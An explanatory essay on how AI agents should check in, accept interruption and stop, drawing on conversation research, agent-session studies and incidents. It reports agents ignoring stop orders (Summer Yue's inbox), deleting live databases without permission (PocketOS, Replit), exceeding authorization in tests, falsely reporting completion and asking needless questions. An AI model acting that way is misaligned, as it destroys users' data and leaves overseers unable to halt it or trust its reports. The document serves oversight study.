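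If an agent revises its plan after every written remark, an engineer may similarly learn to stop making remarks, including the half-formed doubts that might have exposed a mistake.

### What an agent forgets after an interruption

An interruption can also make an agent lose track of something it still had to say. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Patients Cut In*, using simulated phone calls with patients who had recently had cataract surgery. The agent had to ask whether the patient's eye was red and explain when sensitivity to light needs medical attention. The simulated patient interrupted at a set kind of moment, and the agent then received only the words it had said before the interruption.

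The table shows how often each model failed to ask the full question or give all the advice, out of 30 calls for each combination.

| What the patient does | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no" before the agent has finished the question | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Changes the subject during the question | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Says "okay, thanks" partway through the advice | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
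| Changes the subject during the advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without interruptions, the models almost always covered everything. Llama, the worst, missed some of the advice in 13 percent of calls. When the patient changed the subject during the advice, every model answered the new question and never returned to the advice. Saying "no" before the agent finished a question did more harm than changing the subject during the same question, probably because the "no" sounds like an answer, so the agent could record that the patient had no redness when the patient had never heard the word "redness."

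In 35 real calls with a clinical voice agent, Ellis and colleagues found 27 overlaps at moments that mattered for safety. Only three were competitive, like the changes of subject. In 17, the patient started speaking after an early part of the agent's turn that sounded complete, as with "okay, thanks". Friendly acknowledgements may therefore be the more serious problem in practice, even though they did less damage per call.

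Small changes in wording had large and inconsistent effects. When the patient said "Sorry to interrupt" before changing the subject, Gemini's failure rate on the question fell from 67 percent to zero, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60 to 77 percent. Telling the models to resume after an interruption barely reduced failures on the advice. Three models still failed every time, and the fourth failed in 90 percent of calls. These were fast models with reasoning switched off, as live speech requires, so an agent that can reason before replying would probably do better.

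Ellis and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a separate list of everything it must ask or explain. An item stays on the list until the agent has dealt with it, whatever the patient says. They haven't tested this, but it would suit the migration well. Suppose the engineer reads only the first line of a report and replies "great, thanks", when the last line asked about 40 records that the agent couldn't match. The question should stay on the list, and the agent should raise it again before it finishes.

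### Making a stop reach everything

A voice agent has stopped once it falls silent, but an agent with tools may have several actions under way, and some may continue after the model stops generating text. For example, if the engineer presses Stop in the middle of the migration, parts of it may keep running.

| What is under way | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|
| The model is choosing the next step. | Cancel the request and run nothing from a half-finished reply. |
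| A command is copying a batch. | End the command and every process it started, then check what reached the database. |
| A background program is rebuilding an index. | End it, or tell the engineer that it is still running. |
| A second agent is comparing the two databases. | Stop that agent and anything it has started. |
| An approval request is on the engineer's screen. | Withdraw it, so that a late click on "Allow" does nothing. |
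| An email has gone to the support team. | Tell the engineer, since nothing can call it back. |

Most of these rules come from Joshi, who built a desktop harness called Crewroom and tested ten others by hand. A harness should check whether the human has asked it to stop before every tool call and every request to the model. If it checks only once per step, another action can run after the stop request.

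Crewroom itself broke some of the rules. In one mode, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C while the agent was running a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the harness immediately recorded that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. In another test, the harness reported that a command had passed its three-second limit, but the command kept running until it finished.

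A false report like this can be more dangerous than a slow stop. An engineer who believes the copying has ended may start deleting closed accounts by hand while the command is still adding them. The harness should show "stopping" until it has confirmed that the processes have ended, then show "stopped".

The model also needs an accurate account of what happened to each command, because it will rely on it if the engineer later tells it to resume. It can safely run a command that never started, but it should ask before running one that someone refused. If the harness cut off a command and can't determine how far it got, Joshi's wording for the model is "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Without that warning, the agent might copy the same 5,000 customers twice. To keep this record, the harness has to log each action before the action begins. Joshi also warns that a harness designed to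 recover from crashes may restart work that the person stopped on purpose.

After a stop, the engineer needs to know what the agent did and didn't undo. The agent might write:

"I stopped at 16:10. The new database holds 150,000 records, about 12,000 of them from closed accounts. I undid the batch in progress. I sent the support team one email, at 16:05, and can't unsend it. The old database is unchanged and nothing is running."

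Before sending the last sentence, the agent should check it against the list of running processes. Its memory of what it started is weak evidence of what is running, especially if a second agent was also starting processes.

Few agents may be ready for a human to interrupt them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor, uses two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the reason was mostly technical for agents and mostly a lack of legal authority for economic and informational harms. Perez adds that control over an agent is often divided among many parties, so a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere.

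### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described losing control of an email agent that she ran through OpenClaw. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The resulting summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting email.

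Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm to describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when she killed every process on the machine.

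Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds of emails. Goldman adds that Yue had run the agent safely on the test inbox for weeks, and that she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after "Do not do that". The harness may have held Yue's messages in a queue during the run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot fits both explanations. Yue repeated herself and got louder, as speakers do when their turns overlap, but it had no effect.

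*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports experiments on older models in which asking a running agent to stop was unreliable, while having the harness end the loop worked every time. A stop button should therefore act on the harness and its processes without waiting for the model to read anything. It also has to work from wherever the person is likely to be.

Several other precautions would have helped. Keeping standing rules in a file protects them from compaction, and Joshi proposes that the harness also keep the person's messages word for word, up to a size limit. Yue's instruction was only a sentence long, so it would probably have survived. A safer arrangement would have let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, so that no mail would have been lost even if the agent forgot the instruction.

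The weeks of testing were useful but incomplete, because a small inbox never filled the context window. Similarly, the engineer can use 1,000 copied records to test whether the migration agent handles duplicates correctly, but not whether it will still have its instructions after 150,000 records. To check that, the engineer could rehearse the whole run on a copy of the database.

Afterward, the agent admitted breaking Yue's rule and promised not to do it again. A promise like that is worth little if it exists only in the conversation, because the next compaction could remove it too.

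### Finishing, objecting and carrying on

A speaker who hears someone else start talking can finish their sentence, stop and protest, or go on as if nobody else had spoken. Schegloff suggests that going on without any sign of noticing may be the strongest stance, even though the speaker never raises their voice. Friends can do any of these things because neither has authority over the other. An agent that has been told to stop can do the equivalent of all three, but the human has authority over it.

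An interrupted agent should keep working only until things are in a safe state. Munirathinam proposes a draft standard under which an agent ordered to halt may complete the smallest step needed for safety, and must then report and return control. It may not treat an unfinished task as a reason to continue. Without that restriction, an agent partway through a migration could argue that the only safe state is a finished migration.

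Undoing the current step is often better than finishing it. If the agent finishes the batch under way at 16:10, it will copy about 400 more closed accounts, whereas reversing the batch adds none and leaves the database just as consistent. Databases can reverse a batch automatically if its changes are grouped into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all.

Objecting is acceptable too, and often valuable, because the agent may know something the engineer doesn't. But it should stop working before it objects, however polite the objection. A good objection might read: "I've stopped. Customers can't change their addresses while the migration is half done, so I suggest either resuming within the hour or restoring the old system. Which would you like?" Kathy similarly let her husband finish before coming back to her point. If the engineer has read the objection and still wants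 the work stopped, the agent shouldn't repeat it unless something changes.

An agent that carries on after a person tells it to stop takes the decision away from the person who holds it. There is a serious argument for allowing this in rare cases. People press the wrong button and misread reports, and an agent that is sure a stop is a mistake might prevent harm by continuing.

Some invented figures show how demanding that test would be. Suppose that obeying a mistaken stop delays the migration by an hour, while ignoring a justified one creates 40 hours of repairs. If q is the probability that the agent is right to think the stop mistaken, ignoring it is better on average only when:

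q × 1 > (1 − q) × 40

The agent would have to be more than 97.5 percent sure. It should also become less sure as soon as the engineer tells it to stop, because the engineer probably has a reason. At 16:10 the reason was a rule about closed accounts that was not in the agent's instructions or data.

The calculation can also favour disobedience. If the stop would cause 40 hours of harm and ignoring it would risk only one, the agent would need to be just 2.5 percent sure to ignore it. The stronger objection to disobedience is that the agent makes the estimate itself. People need a stop most when the agent's judgement has gone wrong, and an agent with poor judgement may also estimate harm poorly. If it can overrule a stop whenever its own estimate favours doing so, the stop won't protect anyone in those cases.

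If an interruption at some stage would be harmful, the agent should say so in its plan, and the engineer can approve in advance what it will do if it is interrupted at that stage. The agent may follow that arrangement without claiming any right to overrule the engineer.

When a stop comes with another instruction, the agent can treat the two differently. If the engineer writes "stop, and wipe the old database", the agent should stop at once but can ask for confirmation before it wipes anything. The stop only withdraws permission to act, while the wipe is a new and irreversible action.

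### A stop that would corrupt data

The hardest technical case is a change that is unsafe to leave half done. Suppose the agent is giving every customer a new number, which has to match across eight tables in the live database. The human tells it to stop after it has changed three. Customers can't log in until all eight match. Finishing will take 90 seconds, and undoing the change will take ten minutes.

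If the engineer approved a procedure for this stage, the agent should follow it. If not, it should pause and ask: "I've paused with 3 of 8 tables changed, so customers can't log in. I can finish in 90 seconds or undo the change in 10 minutes. Which should I do?" Pausing makes more sense here than when the agent starts the exchange, because someone who has just pressed Stop is probably still at the screen. The plan should also say what happens if no one answers, since customers are locked out in the meantime.

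Perez compares an escalator, which anyone can halt at once, with a chemical plant, which has to shut down in sequence. The European Union's AI Act seems to allow for both. It requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, so that the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that such rules rarely define a safe state. In the migration, the engineer and the agent can define it before copying starts: both databases are usable, no batch is half written and nothing is running in the background.

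It makes sense to offer two stop controls. An ordinary stop would give the agent a fixed time, perhaps a minute, to reach the agreed state. An emergency stop would end every process immediately, whatever condition that left the data in. Yue needed the emergency stop because the agent would have deleted more mail every second it kept working, even if it was shutting down in an orderly way. The engineer should be able to use the emergency stop even after the agent has warned of the consequences, and the harness should switch to it automatically if the time for an ordinary stop runs out.

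### A stop from someone without authority

Suppose a colleague from the sales team sees the agent's reports in a shared channel and writes "Please stop this migration." The colleague has no authority over the database, but may have noticed something important, such as customers who can't place orders.

Anyone nearby may press an escalator's stop button, because the danger is visible and there is no time to find a manager. Perez describes two ways this can fail. People may press the button needlessly, which can injure riders, or they may not press it when someone needs help. In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston while people walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. He later died.

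For most agents, it seems reasonable to let more people pause the work than direct it. If a pause between batches loses only a few minutes, the agent can pause for the colleague and ask the engineer: "Someone in sales has asked me to stop. I've paused after batch 30. Should I continue?" The colleague can't tell the agent to delete records or change the plan. If pausing would cause serious harm, the agent should pass on the warning and keep working until someone with authority replies. The engineer can decide beforehand which rule applies.

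The harness must also identify who sent the message. Joshi's design marks what the person types and treats everything else as data, including web pages, files and text from other agents. If a customer record contains the words "stop all processing", the agent does not treat them as an order. Without that distinction, an outsider could halt the migration by typing a sentence into an address field.

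The right to restart should be narrower than the right to stop. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none had a complete account of when a system may resume. For the migration, a simple rule would let only the engineer or a named deputy restart the copy, after reading what the agent left unfinished. Neither the colleague who asked for the pause nor the agent should be able to lift it.

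## How check-ins fail in real use

An agent can agree on plans, checkpoints and stop rules with an engineer and then not keep to them. Programmers have used agents heavily since 2025, and their session logs and complaints show where check-ins go wrong in everyday work.

### How often each side stops

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An 80-minute copy like the one in the migration would have been rare.

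People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work have to step in when it goes wrong. Harder tasks and the product's default settings may explain part of the change. If experienced users also have longer runs, they have more time to interrupt each one, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they watch more closely.

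Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed runs. The table shows the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
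| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly half of its stops, Claude needed the person to choose or explain something, as in the 14:20 question about duplicate addresses. Other stops were requests for passwords or access, like the 15:30 hand-back. People most often interrupted Claude to supply information that a question might have brought out earlier. A question wouldn't always have worked, since people sometimes realise what they left out only when they see the result.

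Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also reports that Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, but adds that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of runs, while people interrupted in 4.5 percent. These developers may not be typical of Claude Code's users, and the two studies may have counted different things as a request for clarification. It remains unclear whether agents stop to ask more often than people interrupt them.

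People correct agents far more often after a run than during one. In the same sessions, about 46 percent of runs led to a message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Adding interruptions brings the total to 50.2 percent. People often reach a good result through several rounds of correction, so this total is not a failure rate. When a language model rated whole sessions for success, 87.5 percent scored at least 50 out of 100. People pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written nearly all of the final code or none of it.

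OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how the company's researchers used coding agents on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these interventions the agents requested, so they could have been prompt answers to good questions or rescues from mistakes that nobody had flagged.

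People and agents also tend to make different kinds of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each message from a person led to an average of about ten actions by the agent. An agent that follows this division would ask a person which customers to move, but choose the command itself.

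### What developers push back on

Researchers can use session logs to study what went wrong as well as how often someone objected. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model read each session and listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, cutting the list from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

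The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms of breakdown. An episode could have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Form of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | The agent turns a minimal database change into a full migration. |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | The developer wants separate pages of results, and the agent builds endless scrolling. |
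| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | The agent reports a successful upload, but the upload has failed. |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | The new code breaks a feature that used to work. |
| Misdiagnosing a technical problem | 11.56% | The agent blames stored temporary data for a fault in one file. |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | The developer asks for an explanation, and the agent changes the code. |
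| Running a malformed command | 2.87% | The agent uses the wrong file path. |

The largest group includes opposite mistakes. Some agents kept asking for confirmation even after the developer had repeatedly told them not to. Others marked tasks as done without the explicit approval the developer had required. The 38.33 percent is therefore evidence that agents often break the rules people give them, including rules about when to ask, but not of whether they ask too much or too little.

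Most of these episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5 percent, the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.44 percent the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those involved an agent acting without authority, such as finalising a software release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history.

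The study counts an episode only if the developer objected in writing, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed and mistakes that the developer fixed by hand without comment. The percentages are therefore shares of recorded objections and don't measure how often runs go wrong.

Only 9.33 percent of the episodes have a visible resolution. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49 percent and corrected itself in 2.99 percent. The study recorded no episode when an agent caught a mistake before the developer objected, so the 2.99 percent figure isn't evidence that agents almost never correct their own mistakes. In conversation, speakers make most corrections themselves before anyone else steps in, but we can't tell from these logs whether agents do the same.

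Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them, both in code editors and in command-line tools, where people tend to delegate larger tasks. False reports also grew as a share of all breakdowns, though Tang and colleagues found no clear increase within either setting, so the growing use of command-line tools may explain much of the overall rise.

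*SWE-chat* isn't an independent check on these results, because 5,785 of the sessions came from an earlier release of it. Researchers also can't simply rerun old sessions to find out whether newer agents still make the same mistakes. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains that each recorded message responds to what the original agent did. If the developer wrote "you committed that too early" and the new agent hasn't committed anything, the message makes no sense. The paper instead uses a simulated user that infers what the developer wanted and objects only when the new agent gives it a reason. Its replies matched the real ones better than those of other simulators, but scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity.

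### What people complain about and what they miss

Some failures don't appear in logs as objections because people complain about them elsewhere. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 reports and sorted them into 23 categories. The table shows the categories most relevant to check-ins.

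| What the agent did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 763 |
| Gave a false account of what it had done | 679 |
| Worked on things outside the task | 498 |
| Stopped before the task was complete | 301 |
| Took a consequential step without asking (under-asking) | 276 |
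| Asked when it should have gone ahead (over-asking) | 81 |

One user who reported an agent that kept running counted 64 apologies from the agent and 294 attempts to stop itself. Such reports were most common in communities where people run smaller models on their own computers, and these models may get stuck in loops more easily. The total of 1,017 therefore partly reflects which communities the researchers chose.

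The table has more than three times as many Reddit reports of under-asking as of over-asking, but the researchers' own survey gives no reason to treat these counts as a measure of how often the failures happen. The survey gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures and asked whether they had ever encountered them. Each person judged five categories. The share of people who had experienced a failure bore almost no relation to the number of Reddit reports about it, with a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the survey is also a rough guide.

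Participants' memories were also a poor guide to the failures they had experienced. Before reading the descriptions, they had to recall a failure of their own, and nobody mentioned an agent that flattered them or apologised too much. When they later read about this failure, 13 of 16 said they had experienced it.

People rated over-asking as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. Few users are likely to post about a mild annoyance, so the 81 reports of over-asking may be a large undercount.

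Under-asking may also go unreported because people don't notice it. Across the 23 categories, the more serious people considered a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated under-asking as both serious and hard to notice. These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured what the participants would have detected. Still, the result makes sense for check-ins, because every needless question appears on the screen, but nothing appears when the agent fails to ask a question it should have asked.

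A company that relies on complaints to decide when its agents should check in could make them ask too little. Users would complain about interruptions, and the approval fatigue these cause is a good reason to remove some. But users would complain much less about decisions they never knew the agent had made. To find those decisions, the company would have to inspect a sample of runs that drew no complaints.

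### Acting without permission

Researchers can look for unnoticed failures by deciding in advance which actions an agent has no permission to take. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it and which actions the request doesn't authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's private code on the forum without permission.

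The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, so the agents' own behaviour was the only safeguard. A simulated user was available throughout, but replied only when the agent made contact and refused any proposal to go beyond the request. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the model, its settings and the harness. In most of those runs the agent also finished the job, so a test that measured only completion would have counted them as successes. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high reasoning effort (19.1 percent).

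Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and added pressures that might lead an agent to do so again. Ordinary tasks probably involve fewer such pressures. But the researchers checked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

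In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. They did so in 23.5 percent of runs when something harmless in the situation pushed them toward the forbidden action, and in 17.6 percent when somebody had planted a malicious instruction. Many of these failures would therefore still happen even with defences against hostile messages.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6 percent of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. The user's answers may not account for all of it, because an agent cautious enough to ask in a given run might have kept within its instructions anyway. The simulated user also always replied and never approved anything improper. Real users can't be that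 reliable, and they are sometimes in meetings when the agent asks. An agent can also ask about one step and then take another without permission, as seems to have happened in the 14 percent of runs where agents consulted the user and still overstepped.

The agents consulted the user in only 31.8 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 percent. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so they can't show whether agents become more or less likely to overstep over several hours of work.

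An unauthorised action can do damage within seconds, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the live database with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. This also deleted the backups stored with the database, and PocketOS's service was down for 30 hours.

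eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes an agent that deleted a database at PocketOS, although nobody had asked for the deletion or had to confirm it. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for software, which PocketOS had created for routine work without realising that it also gave access to the live system. When Jeremy Crane, the founder, asked the agent to explain, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and added that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the checks were missing whatever the cause.

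Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, Good Morning America reports. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

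Crane called for destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the name of the storage volume or approving the operation by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as a person can, and one with access to its user's inbox can answer an email. A text message to a phone the agent can't access would be safer. A token that couldn't delete live data would have been safer still, because it would have protected the data even if Crane had approved the request without reading it.

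In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident of the same kind, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### The missing move in each failure

Many of these failures happen because the agent leaves out something a speaker would normally do, or does it at the wrong time. Faulty code and malformed commands are different, because an agent could produce them even if it checked in perfectly. The table sorts the other failures by what the agent should have done.

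| Failure | Example | What the agent should have done | Would research on talk predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | It builds endless scrolling when the developer wanted pages. | Show its understanding, or ask, before acting. | Yes, if the agent doesn't detect the gap. |
| Needless question | It keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it to stop. | Treat "go ahead" as covering all the agreed steps. | It predicts the burden on the person, but not the repetition. |
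| Broken plan | It gets approval for one plan and carries out another. | Announce the change and ask again. | It predicts the person's objection, but not the change. |
| False completion | It reports a successful upload that has failed. | Check the result before reporting the end. | No. |
| No hand-back | It repeats the same steps without making progress. | Stop and explain where it is stuck. | Partly, because nobody else is waiting to speak. |

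An agent may fail to ask because it hasn't detected that it misunderstood. Tang and colleagues found that in 44 percent of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer, the request had left out something important. The agent filled the gap with a reasonable guess, and the developer then had to write something like "No, I mean separate pages." This fits Schegloff's account of third-position repair but doesn't test it, because the study recorded only misunderstandings that the developer corrected.

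Turn-taking research does not explain the PocketOS deletion. If the agent was guessing, a person in its place would probably have asked, since people readily ask for clarification in conversation. Even complete certainty about which database it was deleting would not have given the agent permission to delete it, and turn-taking research barely addresses permission.

Once a listener has said "go on", a storyteller doesn't stop after every sentence to check that the listener still wants the story. An agent that keeps asking needless questions has failed to treat the approval as covering a long turn. But research on talk doesn't predict that the agent would keep asking after several complaints. A storyteller who kept checking would soon notice the listener's irritation and stop checking, while an agent may have a habit from training, or a rule in its harness, that outweighs the person's request.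 If the harness is responsible, the person has to change a setting, because rewording the request won't help.

When an agent breaks its plan, people object because they treated the plan as a commitment, but the agent may have a good reason to depart from it. For example, the migration agent might find that the old system limits how fast it can copy records. It could write: "The old system allows only 1,000 records a minute, so the copy will take until about 22:00. Should I continue or wait until tomorrow?" The engineer approved a copy that would take 80 minutes and might not want one that runs into the night.

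False completion has no close counterpart in storytelling, because a story is complete once the teller has told it, and the listeners have heard all of it. An agent's report is separate from its work, so the report can have a clear ending when the work isn't finished. The clearer that ending, the more likely the person is to stop checking. A closing report should therefore include evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as record counts taken directly from both databases. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that the interface supply screenshots or short replays of the work, so that people don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

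In conversation, somebody else usually starts talking before long. During a run, the person may be away, leaving nobody to interrupt the agent. From turn-taking research, one would therefore expect long runs, but not an agent that repeats the same failed step hundreds of times. The harness can prevent this by ending the run after a set number of actions without a new result. It should also make the agent report what it tried, so the person doesn't have to work that out from the log.

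Of these failures, the loss of an instruction from the context window has the least parallel in research on conversation. People forget what they have agreed to, but they often hesitate or ask "Where was I?", and other listeners can remind them. When compaction drops an instruction, the agent carries on as fluently as before, as Summer Yue's email agent did. The person still remembers the instruction and sees no reason to repeat it.

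Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.3 percent of episodes to lost context, but the true share could be higher. They attribute 36.49 percent to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, but this category also includes cases with no more specific explanation. A log can show that the developer gave an instruction without showing whether it was still in the model's context when the agent broke it. The fix depends on which happened, because a rule in a standing file would help an agent that had lost the instruction but might not help one that still had it and didn't follow it.
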